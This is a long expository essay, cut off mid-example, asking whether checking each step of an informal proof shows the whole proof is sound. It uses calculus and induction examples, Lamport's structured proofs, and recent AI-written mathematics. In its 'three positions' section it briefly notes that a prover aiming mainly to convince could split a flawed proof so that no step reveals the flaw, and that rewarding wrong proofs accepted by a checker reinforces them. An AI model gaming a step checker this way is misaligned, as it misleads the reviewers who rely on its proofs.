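# Whether Checking Every Step of an Informal Proof Shows That the Whole Proof Is Sound

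## What it means to check a proof one step at a time

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given other statements that the reader already accepts. Mathematicians write nearly all their proofs in ordinary prose mixed with symbols. These proofs are called informal because other mathematicians, rather than a program, judge whether they are correct by reading them. Even a careful journal article is informal in this sense.

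A formal proof, unlike an informal one, is a list of statements in which each is either an axiom from a predefined set or follows from two earlier statements, some statement A and "A implies the new statement". Nesterov (2026) restates this definition, which David Hilbert gave about a hundred years ago, in *Can AI truly prove anything?*. A computer can check each statement in the list, but a person still has to judge whether the last one expresses the intended theorem. Formalisation means rewriting an informal proof in a language, such as Lean, in which a program can check every inference.

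A reader can also split an informal proof into steps and judge each one separately. A step is a unit of a proof with stated premises, a conclusion, and a reason why the conclusion follows. In a step check, a person or an AI system takes the premises of one step as given and judges only whether the conclusion follows from them. In a whole-proof check, the checker judges how the steps fit together and whether they prove the claimed theorem. A proof is sound if it establishes its theorem. A well-known calculus exercise shows how a proof can pass every step check and still not be sound.

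### A short proof that passes line by line

The exercise concerns the fraction sin(x)/x, with the angle x in radians. At x = 0 the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. It is about 0.9983 at x = 0.1 and about 0.99998 at x = 0.01. The theorem, written lim sin(x)/x = 1 as x → 0, is that the fraction is as close to 1 as we like whenever x is close enough, but not equal, to 0.

Students often prove this with L'Hôpital's rule. When the top and bottom of a fraction both tend to 0, the rule allows a student to replace each by its derivative (its rate of change) and take the limit of the new fraction. The proof has four steps.

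1. As x tends to 0, sin(x) tends to 0, and so does x. Reason: sine is continuous and sin(0) = 0.
2. The derivative of sin(x) is cos(x), and the derivative of x is 1. Reason: these are standard derivatives.
3. As x tends to 0, cos(x)/1 tends to 1. Reason: cosine is continuous and cos(0) = 1.
4. Therefore sin(x)/x tends to 1. Reason: L'Hôpital's rule, with steps 1, 2 and 3.

Steps 1 and 3 are plainly fine, and any table of derivatives confirms step 2. Step 4 takes more care, because L'Hôpital's rule applies only under certain side conditions. The top and bottom must both tend to 0 (or both to infinity), both must have derivatives near 0, the derivative of the bottom must not be 0 there, and the new limit must exist. All of this holds here. A student who ignores the side conditions can get a wrong answer. For example, (x + 1)/(x + 2) tends to 1/2 as x tends to 0, but replacing the top and bottom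 by their derivatives gives 1/1 = 1.

The checker also has to keep track of scope, the part of a proof in which an assumption or definition is in force. These four lines assume that x is close to 0 but never equal to 0. No line states this assumption, but the fraction has no meaning without it. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who argues for a more explicit style of proof-writing, observes in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011) that an assumption in a prose proof stays in force until some unspecified later point, which readers must work out for themselves.

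So every step passes. The trouble lies underneath step 2. Textbooks normally find the derivative of sine by taking a small change h in the angle and rearranging:

(sin(x + h) − sin(x))/h = cos(x) · sin(h)/h + sin(x) · (cos(h) − 1)/h

The derivative is the limit of this expression as h tends to 0. For the answer to be cos(x), sin(h)/h must tend to 1 and (cos(h) − 1)/h must tend to 0. The first limit is the theorem itself, with h in place of x. The second follows from the first, because (cos(h) − 1)/h equals −(sin(h)/h) · sin(h)/(1 + cos(h)), which tends to −1 · 0/2 = 0. Whitman College's calculus textbook therefore proves the limit before finishing the derivative of sine. Using the derivative to prove the limit is circular, as The Math Doctors' *Limit of sin(x)/x* warns, so that proof fails even though the theorem is true.

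A dependency graph, a diagram of which steps use the conclusions of which others, can reveal the circle. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) defines one for proofs divided into "modules", each with its premises, its conclusion and a written argument. An arrow runs from one module to another exactly when the first module's argument uses the second's conclusion. The paper requires that no path of arrows return to its start, which rules out circular arguments. The graph for the four lines above has three arrows, from step 4 to steps 1, 2 and 3, and no loop. The loop appears only when somebody writes out the missing argument for step 2, because that argument uses step 4.

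Even then, every step would pass its check. Deriving the derivative from the limit is correct, and so is deriving the limit from the derivative. A checker who sees one derivation at a time and takes its premises as given will find no error. To find the loop, someone has to check which results depend on which. Hilbert's definition prevents loops in a formal proof by requiring each entry to rest only on earlier entries. An informal proof also keeps its own lines in order, but that order does not extend to the facts it cites from elsewhere.

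A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes a step or a proof that is wrong. In this example, the checker made no false acceptances on the steps, but it falsely accepted the proof as a whole.

Step 2 has a gap, meaning that it needs reasoning it does not supply. Every informal proof has gaps, since nobody writes down everything, and most of them are harmless. Lamport advises writers to distrust them anyway, because "every gap could hide an error that makes the entire result wrong". The number of gaps depends partly on the proof's granularity, which is how much reasoning the writer puts into each step. A lecturer might write the whole L'Hôpital proof on one line, while a textbook author might use ten lines and work out the derivative of sine in full. No rule fixes the right step size. Lamport lets it depend on the reader when the aim is to convince someone else, and asks for more detail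 at the slightest doubt when the aim is to find one's own mistakes. Barkallah and colleagues note that a writer could put an entire complex proof in a single module without breaking their definition, so they separately require modules to be short.

Whether the four lines are circular, however, depends on how the author defines sine, a point that contributors raise in FeDeX_LaTeX's forum thread *Is it really circular to prove the sinx/x limit with L'Hopital?*. Some advanced courses define sine as the infinite sum x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − … and differentiate it term by term. This gives cosine without using the limit, so the same four lines become a sound proof, though a roundabout one, since dividing the sum by x shows the limit at once. One of two identically worded proofs can therefore be sound and the other circular, because they rely on different definitions that neither proof states.

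The usual repair has a similar problem. The Math Doctors compare three areas in a circle of radius 1: a triangle, the slice of the circle that contains it, and a larger triangle around the slice. For a small positive angle t, this gives sin(t) < t < tan(t), and hence cos(t) < sin(t)/t < 1. Since cos(t) tends to 1 as t tends to 0, sin(t)/t must tend to 1 as well. A reader of the page objected that this takes the area of a circle for granted, and that every proof of the area he had seen assumes the limit. The site replied that a non-circular proof should be possible from the right starting points, but that it would have to begin by defining the area of a circle. That is a fair answer, but the checker must still decide how far to trace the assumptions behind the written steps.

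### Why the question matters now

Filling in the details for this limit takes a few minutes, and the theorem has been established for centuries. Neither is true of the proofs that AI systems now write. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model. The Indian Express reported that they form 372 families of results, and that OpenAI's repository lists a Lean formalisation for 300 of the 719 main results still in it, or about 42 per cent. The other 419 rest on informal proofs. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and a referee can easily spend longer than that on one paper.

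OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Someone checking either of those two papers step by step could have approved every line if they took the cited construction as given. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

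Some AI results come with formal proofs. OpenAI had a model write a Lean certificate for each result in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Other results have to be checked by human readers. OpenAI has also claimed a result on Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, with a proof of 1,147 pages. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof and want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes credible only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it,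 and that human attention is too scarce for the number of results now appearing. Their essay is a polemic against AI mathematics, but readers can accept its point about attention without sharing that hostility.

Many mathematicians already use AI systems to check proofs too. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes colleagues who run their drafts through a model before posting them. He and his co-workers also had a model extract the main theorems of recent papers and search for counterexamples, which tests a theorem without checking the steps of its proof. The model reported major errors in about 6 per cent of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, and in two of 137 papers (1.5 per cent) from the following two months. With only two papers in the later group, this is at best weak evidence that the error rate fell. Gehrunger thinks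 that authors had probably fixed their mistakes with AI help before posting, but he adds that models may also be worse at detecting errors in arguments that a model wrote.

Other automatic checkers work step by step. Barkallah and colleagues test theirs on Hard2Verify, a collection of 200 AI-written proofs for competition problems in which every step is labeled correct or incorrect. A whole proof counts as correct exactly when all its steps do, so the scoring rule assumes that correct steps make a sound proof. How much this matters depends on how people assigned the labels, since someone who has read the entire proof may mark one particular step incorrect because of a fault in the proof's overall structure.

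Developers can also use these verdicts in training, by rewarding a model when a checker accepts its proof. If the proof is wrong, the reward makes the model more likely to write similar bad proofs. Barkallah and colleagues call reliable verification a bottleneck for such training. They cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, a Google system that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50 per cent accurate when it graded Olympiad proofs.

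### Three positions

On one view, checking every step is enough if the proof is explicit. Suppose each step names every fact and assumption it uses and relies only on what comes before it, and the last step is the theorem itself. Then a wrong proof must contain a wrong step, and a careful checker can find it.

Others hold that checking each step catches many errors but misses those that lie outside the individual inferences. Every inference can be right while a definition, a side condition, a cited result or the connection between two steps is wrong, so somebody must also check the proof as a whole.

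The remaining view is that the answer depends on who chooses the steps, usually the prover (the person or AI system that writes the proof). If the prover chose the steps to expose mistakes, finding no errors in any step is good evidence that the whole proof is sound. But a prover that aims mainly to convince can divide a flawed proof so that no single step shows the flaw.

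## The case that checked steps are enough

The case for checking informal proofs step by step starts from formal proofs, where checking every line is enough. By Hilbert's definition, each entry Aᵢ in a formal proof is an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ ("if Aⱼ, then Aᵢ"). For example, if P and P ⇒ Q are axioms, then the sequence P, P ⇒ Q, Q is a proof of Q.

If the axioms are true, so is every entry. Suppose some entry were false, and let Aᵢ be the first false one. It cannot be an axiom, so it follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ ("if Aⱼ, then Aᵢ"). Both are true because they come before the first false entry, so Aᵢ must be true as well, which is a contradiction. A checker therefore only needs to approve each entry and read the last one to see what it states.

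Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article whose proofs use only a fixed list of axioms and a single rule of inference. An informal proof has no such list and uses many rules, so a defender of step checking has to say what takes the place of the fixed axioms and the single rule.

### Five conditions and a proof that they suffice

Take an informal proof laid out as a numbered list of steps, each with stated premises and a conclusion. The proof is sound if it meets five conditions:

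1. Each term means the same thing throughout.
2. Each conclusion follows from its stated premises.
3. Each premise is an assumption in scope, an earlier conclusion, or an established outside result whose side conditions hold.
4. No step depends on itself, either directly or through other steps and cited results.
5. The last line is the claimed theorem.

If an author temporarily assumes A and derives B, then outside the scope of that assumption the author may use only "if A, then B". The last line must also depend only on the theorem's own hypotheses, or the author has proved a weaker theorem.

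The argument uses induction, showing that a claim holds for each step if it holds for every earlier step. The claim for step k is that its conclusion is true whenever the assumptions in scope at that step are true. Suppose the claim holds for every step before k, and consider any case in which the assumptions in scope at step k are true. Condition 3 allows three kinds of premise. Assumptions in scope are true in this case. Earlier conclusions are true because the claim holds for earlier steps and, by condition 1, their words have not changed meaning since. Established outside results are true, and they apply here because their side conditions hold. All the premises of step k are therefore true, and by condition 2 so is its conclusion. The same reasoning covers step 1, which has no earlier conclusions to use. The claim therefore holds for every step, including the last, whose conclusion is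 the theorem by condition 5.

This argument has not used condition 4, because condition 3 already rules out loops within the list. Condition 4 is needed for results cited from elsewhere, as in the circular proof that sin(x)/x tends to 1. The last line of that proof is true, but the proof gives someone who doubts it no reason to believe it. The other conditions ensure only that the last line is true, so condition 4 is needed to make the proof a reason for believing it.

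The induction also shows where to look for an error. If a proof meets conditions 1, 3, 4 and 5 but its theorem is false, some step is the first to reach a false conclusion. That step's premises are all true, so its conclusion does not follow from them, and a checker could in principle see this by looking at that step alone.

A step check tests only condition 2. The other four conditions involve the rest of the proof or the works it cites. The case for "yes" therefore depends on whether a writer can lay out a proof so explicitly that a reader can test these conditions, too, through small, separate checks.

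### Lamport's hierarchical proofs

Lamport shows how to do this with a short proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. It relies on the mean value theorem. Suppose a function f is continuous from a to b, endpoints included, and has a derivative everywhere strictly between them. The theorem states that at some point x between a and b, the derivative equals the average rate of change:

f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a)

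For example, a car that averages 60 kilometres an hour over a trip must be travelling at exactly 60 at some moment. Spivak's corollary is that if f′(x) > 0 for all x in an interval, then f is increasing there, meaning f(a) < f(b) whenever a < b in the interval.

Spivak proves in four sentences the corollary that a function f is increasing on an interval if its derivative is positive there. He takes two points a < b in the interval and uses the mean value theorem to find an x between them where f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). Since f′(x) is positive, the fraction is positive, and since b − a is also positive, f(b) must be greater than f(a). Lamport numbers these assertions and asks for a reason for each.

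The first one already fails. "Let a and b be two points in the interval with a < b" presupposes that two such points exist, and Spivak's definition of an interval allows a single point or no points at all. The last line has a fault too, because it is f(b) > f(a) and not the corollary. An experienced reader mends both faults without noticing them. Lamport writes the repairs down, and the proof becomes:

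1. It suffices to assume that (1.1) a and b are points in the interval I and (1.2) a < b, and to prove f(b) > f(a). Reason: the definition of an increasing function.
2. Some x between a and b has f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). Reason: the mean value theorem applies, because f has a derivative throughout I (by hypothesis) and I contains the points a < b (by 1.1 and 1.2).
3. Every x between a and b has f′(x) > 0. Reason: by 1.1, each such x lies in I, where the derivative is positive by hypothesis.
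4. (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) > 0. Reason: steps 2 and 3.
5. Q.E.D. Reason: by 1.2, b − a > 0, so step 4 gives f(b) > f(a), and by step 1 this proves the corollary.

Every proof in Lamport's style must end with the step "Q.E.D.", which stands for whatever the proof is supposed to establish. If the preceding steps prove the wrong thing, this last step will have no good justification, so checking it like any other step also checks condition 5.

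The writer then expands the proof level by level. Lamport imagines a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion. Why does the mean value theorem apply in step 2? It requires f to be continuous from a to b, and no line establishes that. The answer is a theorem 36 pages earlier in Spivak's book, which states that a differentiable function is continuous. Step 2 now gets a proof of its own:

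- 2.1. f is differentiable from a to b. Reason: 1.1 and the hypothesis.
- 2.2. f is continuous from a to b. Reason: 2.1 and the earlier theorem.
- 2.3. Q.E.D. Reason: 2.1, 2.2 and the mean value theorem.

An unstated side condition is now a step that somebody can check. The child could keep asking questions, since step 2.1 relies on the fact that an interval containing a and b also contains every point between them. Readers who are satisfied sooner can skip the lower levels.

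Lamport's proof format also tracks scope. A step in his ASSUME/PROVE form lists temporary assumptions and a goal, and the author may use those assumptions only inside the proof of that step. The numbering shows which facts are available. The proof of step 3.3.4, for example, may cite earlier steps at its own level (3.3.1 to 3.3.3) and at the levels above it (3.1 and 3.2, then 1 and 2). It may not cite 2.4.1, which may depend on an assumption made only for step 2 or step 2.4. *Making Math More Rigorous* (2022), a later article by Lamport, describes the same idea as a running record of the current goal and the usable facts. A checker who has this record can test much of condition 3 by comparing numbers. The modules that Barkallah and colleagues use for automatic checking serve a similar purpose.

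Lamport also wrote the Spivak proof in TLA+, his formal language for describing computer systems, and a program checked it. The formal version follows the five steps above with one addition and assumes five simple facts about real numbers. In this small example, the structured prose was already close to a formal proof.

### Lamport's evidence

Lamport came to the method while proving that algorithms work correctly. In a note on *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls getting lost in the details and forgetting what he had already proved. *How to Write a Proof* (1993) describes errors he found by restructuring proofs. One was in the half-page proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem in John Kelley's topology textbook. The theorem states that if each of two sets can be paired one-to-one with part of the other, then the two sets can be paired completely. Lamport was expanding the proof for an introductory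 class and had written five pages when he realised it was wrong. About twenty years later he reread it, found nothing wrong, and began to doubt his memory. He then started rewriting it as a structured proof and found the error again within minutes.

He had a similar experience with the computer scientist Martín Abadi. They had written conventional proofs for a paper and found them convincing. When they restructured the proofs, they found a serious mistake in almost every one, although the theorems were correct. In their next project, they repeatedly sketched a proof of a conjecture on the blackboard, then discovered that the conjecture was false when they tried to write the proof out in full.

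These stories show that careful people miss errors in prose that they can find when they have to give a reason for each line. They do not show how much the format helped, because Lamport was also reading slowly and suspiciously. Writing a structured proof does not guarantee that the writer will find an error. Lamport tells of a mathematician who wrote one by hand to look for Kelley's error and missed it, then found it while typing the proof for Lamport to read.

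In the 1993 paper, Lamport also estimates that "as many as a third" of papers in mathematical journals have incorrect theorems or proofs. The evidence is anecdotal, as he acknowledged, and he explains its source in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022). George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, read papers unusually carefully when he reviewed them for *Mathematical Reviews*. Lamport read 51 of Bergman's reviews and judged that 17 reported a serious error. He later checked all 84 that Bergman wrote and counted 28, again exactly a third.

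The sample is small and not random, and it comes mainly from one field, ring theory. Lamport alone decided which mistakes were serious, and in the recount he classified one borderline review so as to reach the same total as before. The figure also covers incorrect proofs as well as incorrect theorems, and in *Errors in Proofs* (2019) Lamport apologised for having said in talks that a third of papers contain incorrect theorems. Only 11 of the 84 reviews, about 13 per cent, reported an incorrect result. The counts are good evidence that serious errors sometimes get past referees, but they are no basis for estimating an error rate across mathematics. They also don't show how many of those errors structured proofs would have prevented. Two of the false theorems in the original sample were false because they relied on other papers that were wrong, and better structure in the citing papers would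 not have exposed that.

Lamport claims only that structuring a proof makes errors less likely, and he thinks authors still have to be honest about what is obvious. His rule is to expand a proof until every statement at the lowest level seems obvious, and then to go one level further.

### Informal proofs as sketches of formal ones

Even at the lowest level, Lamport's reasons are usually in prose, so a checker still has to decide whether each conclusion follows. On a common view, a step is good if someone could expand it into formal inferences. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls it the standard view that a proof is rigorous if and only if someone could routinely translate it into a formal proof. He traces this view to the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane and to Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under that name and held that the translation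 should be "no more than an exercise of patience".

Mac Lane's 1934 doctoral dissertation gives some idea of what "routine" means. It lists twenty or twenty-five rules for ordinary moves in a proof, such as substituting a definition or using a cited theorem in the only possible way. Mac Lane observed that an author could shorten many formal proofs to an ordered list of the rules to apply. A reader who knew the rules could then rebuild the missing lines.

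Hamami points out that, besides a definition of rigour, the standard view needs an account of how mathematicians judge proofs in practice and a reason to believe that the proofs they approve are translatable. In his account, readers learn theorems and patterns of inference during their training, and they check a proof step by step, breaking each inference into smaller ones until they recognise every piece. He concludes that the view is sturdier than its critics suppose, but that studies of how mathematicians judge proofs could count against it.

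The philosopher Jody Azzouni holds a related view, that an informal proof indicates a formal derivation without being an abbreviation of one. Mathematicians can take large steps because they have learned what he calls inference packages, and they can know a theorem without being able to write out the derivation. The derivation is still the public standard, and an informal proof fails if nobody can reproduce its reasoning formally.

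Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, defends the standard view partly from experience. Researchers have written machine-checked proofs of most undergraduate mathematics and of some very hard theorems, including the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres. Avigad reports that when they start on a new theorem, they ask how to formalise it and how long it will take, and hardly ever doubt that it can be done. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Proof* (2026), which discusses the long dispute over this view, likewise grants that a proof nobody could formalise would be a sign of something odd.

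Critics such as Yehuda Rav, whom Avigad quotes, object that the view leaves out what readers contribute. Rav notes that mathematicians usually assert in a proof that one thing follows from another without showing why. Readers supply the missing links from their understanding of the subject, which Rav thinks no formal system captures. Avigad agrees that expert readers use such knowledge, but he finds "meaning" and "understanding" too vague to explain what makes a proof correct. He also argues that if correctness had nothing to do with formal proof, it would be a mystery why ordinary proofs can be formalised so regularly.

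Another difficulty, raised by Tanswell in *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs* (2015), is that each informal proof corresponds to too many formal ones. Spivak's four sentences, for example, could become a proof in set theory or in the type theory that Lean uses, with any of several constructions of the real numbers and any of several proofs of the mean value theorem. Nothing in the prose selects one of these, so it is unclear which formal proof is supposed to make the informal one correct. Avigad replies that the variety is an advantage, because a reader needs only one route to a formal proof and having several makes it more likely that at least one will work.

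That reply is convincing for a proof as a whole, but when a proof is checked in pieces, the formal versions chosen for the steps must also fit together. Some authors count 0 as a natural number and others do not, so one checker may approve the step "0 is a natural number" under the first convention, while another approves "every natural number n has a reciprocal 1/n" under the second. Each step has a valid formal version, but together they imply that 0 has a reciprocal. Condition 1 rules this out, and it is easy to enforce when the writer states every definition. Tanswell's objection is therefore strongest when authors leave their definitions unstated.

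Brendan Larvor argues in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* (2022), a reply to Avigad, that translating an informal proof into a formal one is a creative act if informal proofs are more than strings of symbols. Someone checking steps may therefore supply an idea the author never had, and so approve a better proof than the one on the page. Lamport's remedy is to make the author write the detail, which leaves the checker less to invent but does not settle how much detail is enough.

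### Small errors in long proofs

Someone can accept the five conditions and still doubt that any checker is good enough to rely on. Suppose that each step that has passed its check is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n steps are right is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls quickly as proofs get longer:

| Chance that a passed step is wrong | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
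|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Avigad uses the one-per-cent figures to raise a difficulty for the standard view, which he defends. Even a short paper can contain hundreds of inferences, a formal derivation can need thousands, and one bad inference is enough to invalidate a proof.

The induction still holds, since it states only what follows if every step is right. This arithmetic concerns how confident a reader should be that every step is right, which depends almost entirely on p, the chance that a given step is wrong. If p is small enough, the reader can be confident without assuming that errors are independent, because the chance that at least one of n steps is wrong is at most n times p. With 200 steps and p at 0.001, the probability that all the steps are right is at least 0.8. With p at 0.01, n times p is 2, so the bound gives no assurance.

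Repeated checks can raise the probability that every step of a proof is right. Suppose an author gets 5 per cent of steps wrong, and a checker misses one wrong step in ten but never rejects a correct one. If a proof of 200 steps passes in full, the probability that all of them are right is about 0.35. If a second checker with the same miss rate also passes it, the probability rises to about 0.90, and a third raises it to about 0.99. These figures assume that the checkers miss errors independently. Two runs of the same AI model may well overlook the same mistake, in which case the second run raises the probability much less.

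Writers can also lower p by using smaller steps, but this helps only if accuracy improves faster than the number of steps grows. Splitting each of 200 steps into ten gains nothing if each new step is a tenth as likely to be wrong. If each is a hundredth as likely to be wrong, so that p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the probability that every step is right rises from 0.13 to 0.82. Lamport is in effect betting on such an improvement when he advises writers to go one level deeper. Reading the proof as a whole does not avoid the problem either, since the reader still has to judge the same inferences.

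The philosopher David Hume made a more radical version of the objection in 1739, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He grants that the rules of mathematics are infallible but points out that the people who apply them are not. Adding a long column of figures, for example, can be reduced to a series of additions of two numbers, and if each of these were certain, the total would be certain too. Since nobody is certain of a long total, Hume infers that nobody is entirely certain of a single addition. In the notation above, a product of ones is one, so if the product is less than one, some factor must be too.

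Hume then argues that a person who estimates the reliability of their own judgement may be wrong about that estimate, and about the estimate of the estimate, and so on without end. He claims that each new doubt lowers confidence until no belief remains. The conclusion does not follow, because infinitely many reductions can leave a large remainder if they shrink fast enough. If the first doubt removes a tenth of a person's confidence, the next a hundredth of what is left, the next a thousandth, and so on, about 89 per cent survives. It is also unclear why each new reflection should lower confidence, since a person may find that they have been too cautious.

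Hume observes that a mathematician grows more confident in a proof each time he goes over it, and more confident still when his friends and then the learned world approve it. He also notes that merchants do not rely only on their accountant's skill, because the way they arrange the accounts gives them additional security. He presumably has in mind something like double-entry bookkeeping, in which a slip in one place makes two totals disagree.

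### How mathematicians keep long proofs reliable

Avigad similarly argues that published proofs are right more often than the table would suggest because mathematicians build in protection against mistakes. They reduce the information a reader has to check, write in ways that make mistakes easy to spot, and look for more than one way to reach the same result. If three independent routes each fail a quarter of the time, all three will fail only one time in 64.

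He lists eight habits that serve these ends: reasoning by analogy, dividing proofs into modules, generalising, using algebraic abstraction, collecting examples, classifying objects, developing alternative approaches, and visualising. Analogy, for example, reduces the amount to check. Someone who knows why every whole number greater than 1 factors uniquely into primes can follow the corresponding proof for the Gaussian integers (numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers and i² = −1) by concentrating on the places where the two systems differ.

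Readers can find mistakes by testing steps against examples. Suppose a proof about groups, which are systems with a multiplication-like operation, uses the rule (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ. The rule is familiar from arithmetic, but it can fail when ab and ba differ. A reader who keeps a few such groups in mind, such as the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, will notice the mistake. Generalising a lemma also helps. If the lemma is false, weaker assumptions and a stronger conclusion make it easier to find a counterexample, so readers are more likely to notice.

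Alternative proofs of a theorem provide redundancy. Mathematicians have published more than two hundred proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a central theorem that concerns which numbers leave the same remainders as perfect squares, and nobody's confidence in it depends on one step of one proof. According to SciLogs' *Leslie Lamport thinks your proofs are bad*, the mathematician Michael Atiyah made a similar point against Lamport at a forum in Heidelberg, comparing a good theorem to a building, which does not collapse because of a hole in one window. The post replies that people who wrote wrong papers may also have believed that they understood the overall structure.

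A 200-step proof with a 0.01 chance of error at each step very probably contains a wrong step, but its theorem may still be true and the step may be easy to fix. Lamport and Abadi's first set of faulty proofs had correct theorems, and *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* discusses accepted proofs with real mistakes that other experts can correct without significant new mathematics. Adding up the chance of error across steps therefore overstates the risk that the theorem is false, but not the risk that the proof as written contains a mistake.

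Avigad's account supports the case for step checking less than it may seem to. Larvor argues that critics of the standard view can accept all the advice in Avigad's list, since it favours neither side's account of correctness. Much of the advice is also not about checking steps. Trying a theorem on examples or finding a second proof gives evidence that the theorem is true, but does not show that the first proof is sound.

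Dividing a proof into modules is the habit that most directly helps a step checker. A reader who knows what a lemma states can use it without rereading its proof, and an author can often repair that proof without changing anything else. But the person checking the next step then sees only the lemma's statement, so it has to be exactly right. Avigad notes that a common mistake is to leave out a hypothesis that holds in the setting the author has in mind.

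## The case that errors move into definitions, side conditions and cited results

People who think checking every step is not enough argue that errors can go unnoticed in the definitions the steps share, the side conditions of the rules they use, and the results they cite, because each check takes these as given.

Most of these errors violate condition 1 (each term keeps one meaning) or condition 3 (each premise used is allowed in the proof).

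### Definitions

Here is a proof that every positive whole number has at least two divisors, where a divisor of n is a positive whole number that divides n exactly.

1. Every positive whole number has a prime divisor. Reason: 1 is prime and divides itself, and if n is greater than 1, its smallest divisor above 1 is prime.
2. Any number with a prime divisor has at least two divisors. Reason: a prime p has two divisors, 1 and p, and both of them divide every multiple of p.
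3. Every positive whole number has at least two divisors. Reason: steps 1 and 2.

The theorem is false, because 1 has only one divisor. In step 1, a prime is any positive whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself, which includes 1. In step 2, a prime must also be greater than 1, since otherwise p and 1 could be the same number. Each step is correct under its own definition, and step 3 follows from them if "prime" has a single meaning. Condition 1 fails, but a checker who sees one step at a time has no reason to notice. To catch the error, someone has to compare the definitions across all the steps. Some tables of primes from the early twentieth century included 1, so an author who combines an old source with a modern one could make this mistake while quoting both correctly.

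A proof can also use a definition consistently even though nothing satisfies it. For example, a proof could define a positive whole number as "final" if no whole number is larger, but no such number exists.

1. If N is final, then N² ≤ N. Reason: N² is a whole number, so it is not larger than N.
2. If N is final, then N = 1. Reason: dividing N² ≤ N by N gives N ≤ 1.

This short proof meets all five conditions, and its theorem, that every final number equals 1, is true because there are no final numbers to contradict it. For the same reason, it is true that every final number is even and that every final number is odd. Such theorems are harmless until an author adds a line such as "therefore 1 is the largest whole number". That line assumes that a final number exists, which nobody has proved, so it breaks condition 3. Mathematicians call this argument Perron's paradox, after Oskar Perron.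 A checker can guard against this error by asking for one example of the defined object before reading any theorems about it.

An AI system made the same mistake in a proof about curves. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the errors in 888 AI-written proofs. One problem was to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter among smooth closed curves that enclose a given area. The AI system showed that a shortest curve must have the same curvature everywhere and therefore be a circle, and it concluded that the circle is the shortest curve. The expert marked this last step as a fatal error because the system had never shown that a shortest curve exists. The nineteenth-century geometer Jakob Steiner left the same gap in his proofs of this theorem.

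The same AI proof also used a definition inconsistently. It defined a vector pointing to the right of the curve, then applied a curvature formula that assumes a vector pointing to the left, which reverses the sign of the curvature. But a curvature that is constant under one convention is constant under the other, so the argument still holds, and the expert marked the slip as recoverable. When a definition changes within a proof, someone who understands the argument must decide whether the change matters.

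### Side conditions

A well-known false proof concludes that all horses have the same colour. It uses induction on the number of horses in a group.

1. In a group of one horse, all the horses have the same colour. Reason: there is only one.
2. Suppose that every group of n horses has a single colour, and number the horses in a group of n + 1. Then horses 1 to n share a colour, and so do horses 2 to n + 1. Reason: each of these is a group of n horses.
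3. All n + 1 horses have the same colour. Reason: the two groups overlap, and overlapping groups that each have a single colour must have the same one.
4. Every group of horses has a single colour. Reason: steps 1 to 3 and induction.

The rule in step 3 is correct, but its side condition is that at least one horse belongs to both groups. With three horses, one group is horses 1 and 2 and the other is horses 2 and 3, so horse 2 belongs to both. With two horses, n is 1, so one group contains only horse 1 and the other only horse 2. The groups do not overlap, so nothing links their colours. The argument fails only here, because if every pair of horses matched in colour, the rest of the induction would correctly show that all horses match.

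A checker who imagines a group of five or fifty horses will approve step 3, and a checker who accepts "the two groups overlap" as a premise will approve it for any n. That premise violates condition 3 because it is neither an assumption of the proof nor established by an earlier step. A checker can catch the error by writing the side condition as a separate claim, "some horse belongs to both groups", and testing it on the smallest n the proof allows. Spivak's proof about increasing functions also left out a side condition, but that condition holds.

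### Cited results

An author can also misremember a theorem. Let fₙ be the function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals n for 0 < x < 1/n and 0 elsewhere. Its graph is a rectangle that becomes taller and narrower as n grows. An author might argue that the area under the graph shrinks to 0.

1. For each fixed x, fₙ(x) tends to 0 as n grows. Reason: fₙ(0) is always 0, and if x is positive, fₙ(x) is 0 as soon as 1/n is no larger than x.
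2. The limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. Reason: a standard theorem about exchanging limits and integrals.
3. The integral of fₙ tends to 0. Reason: by step 1 the limit function is 0 everywhere, and its integral is 0.

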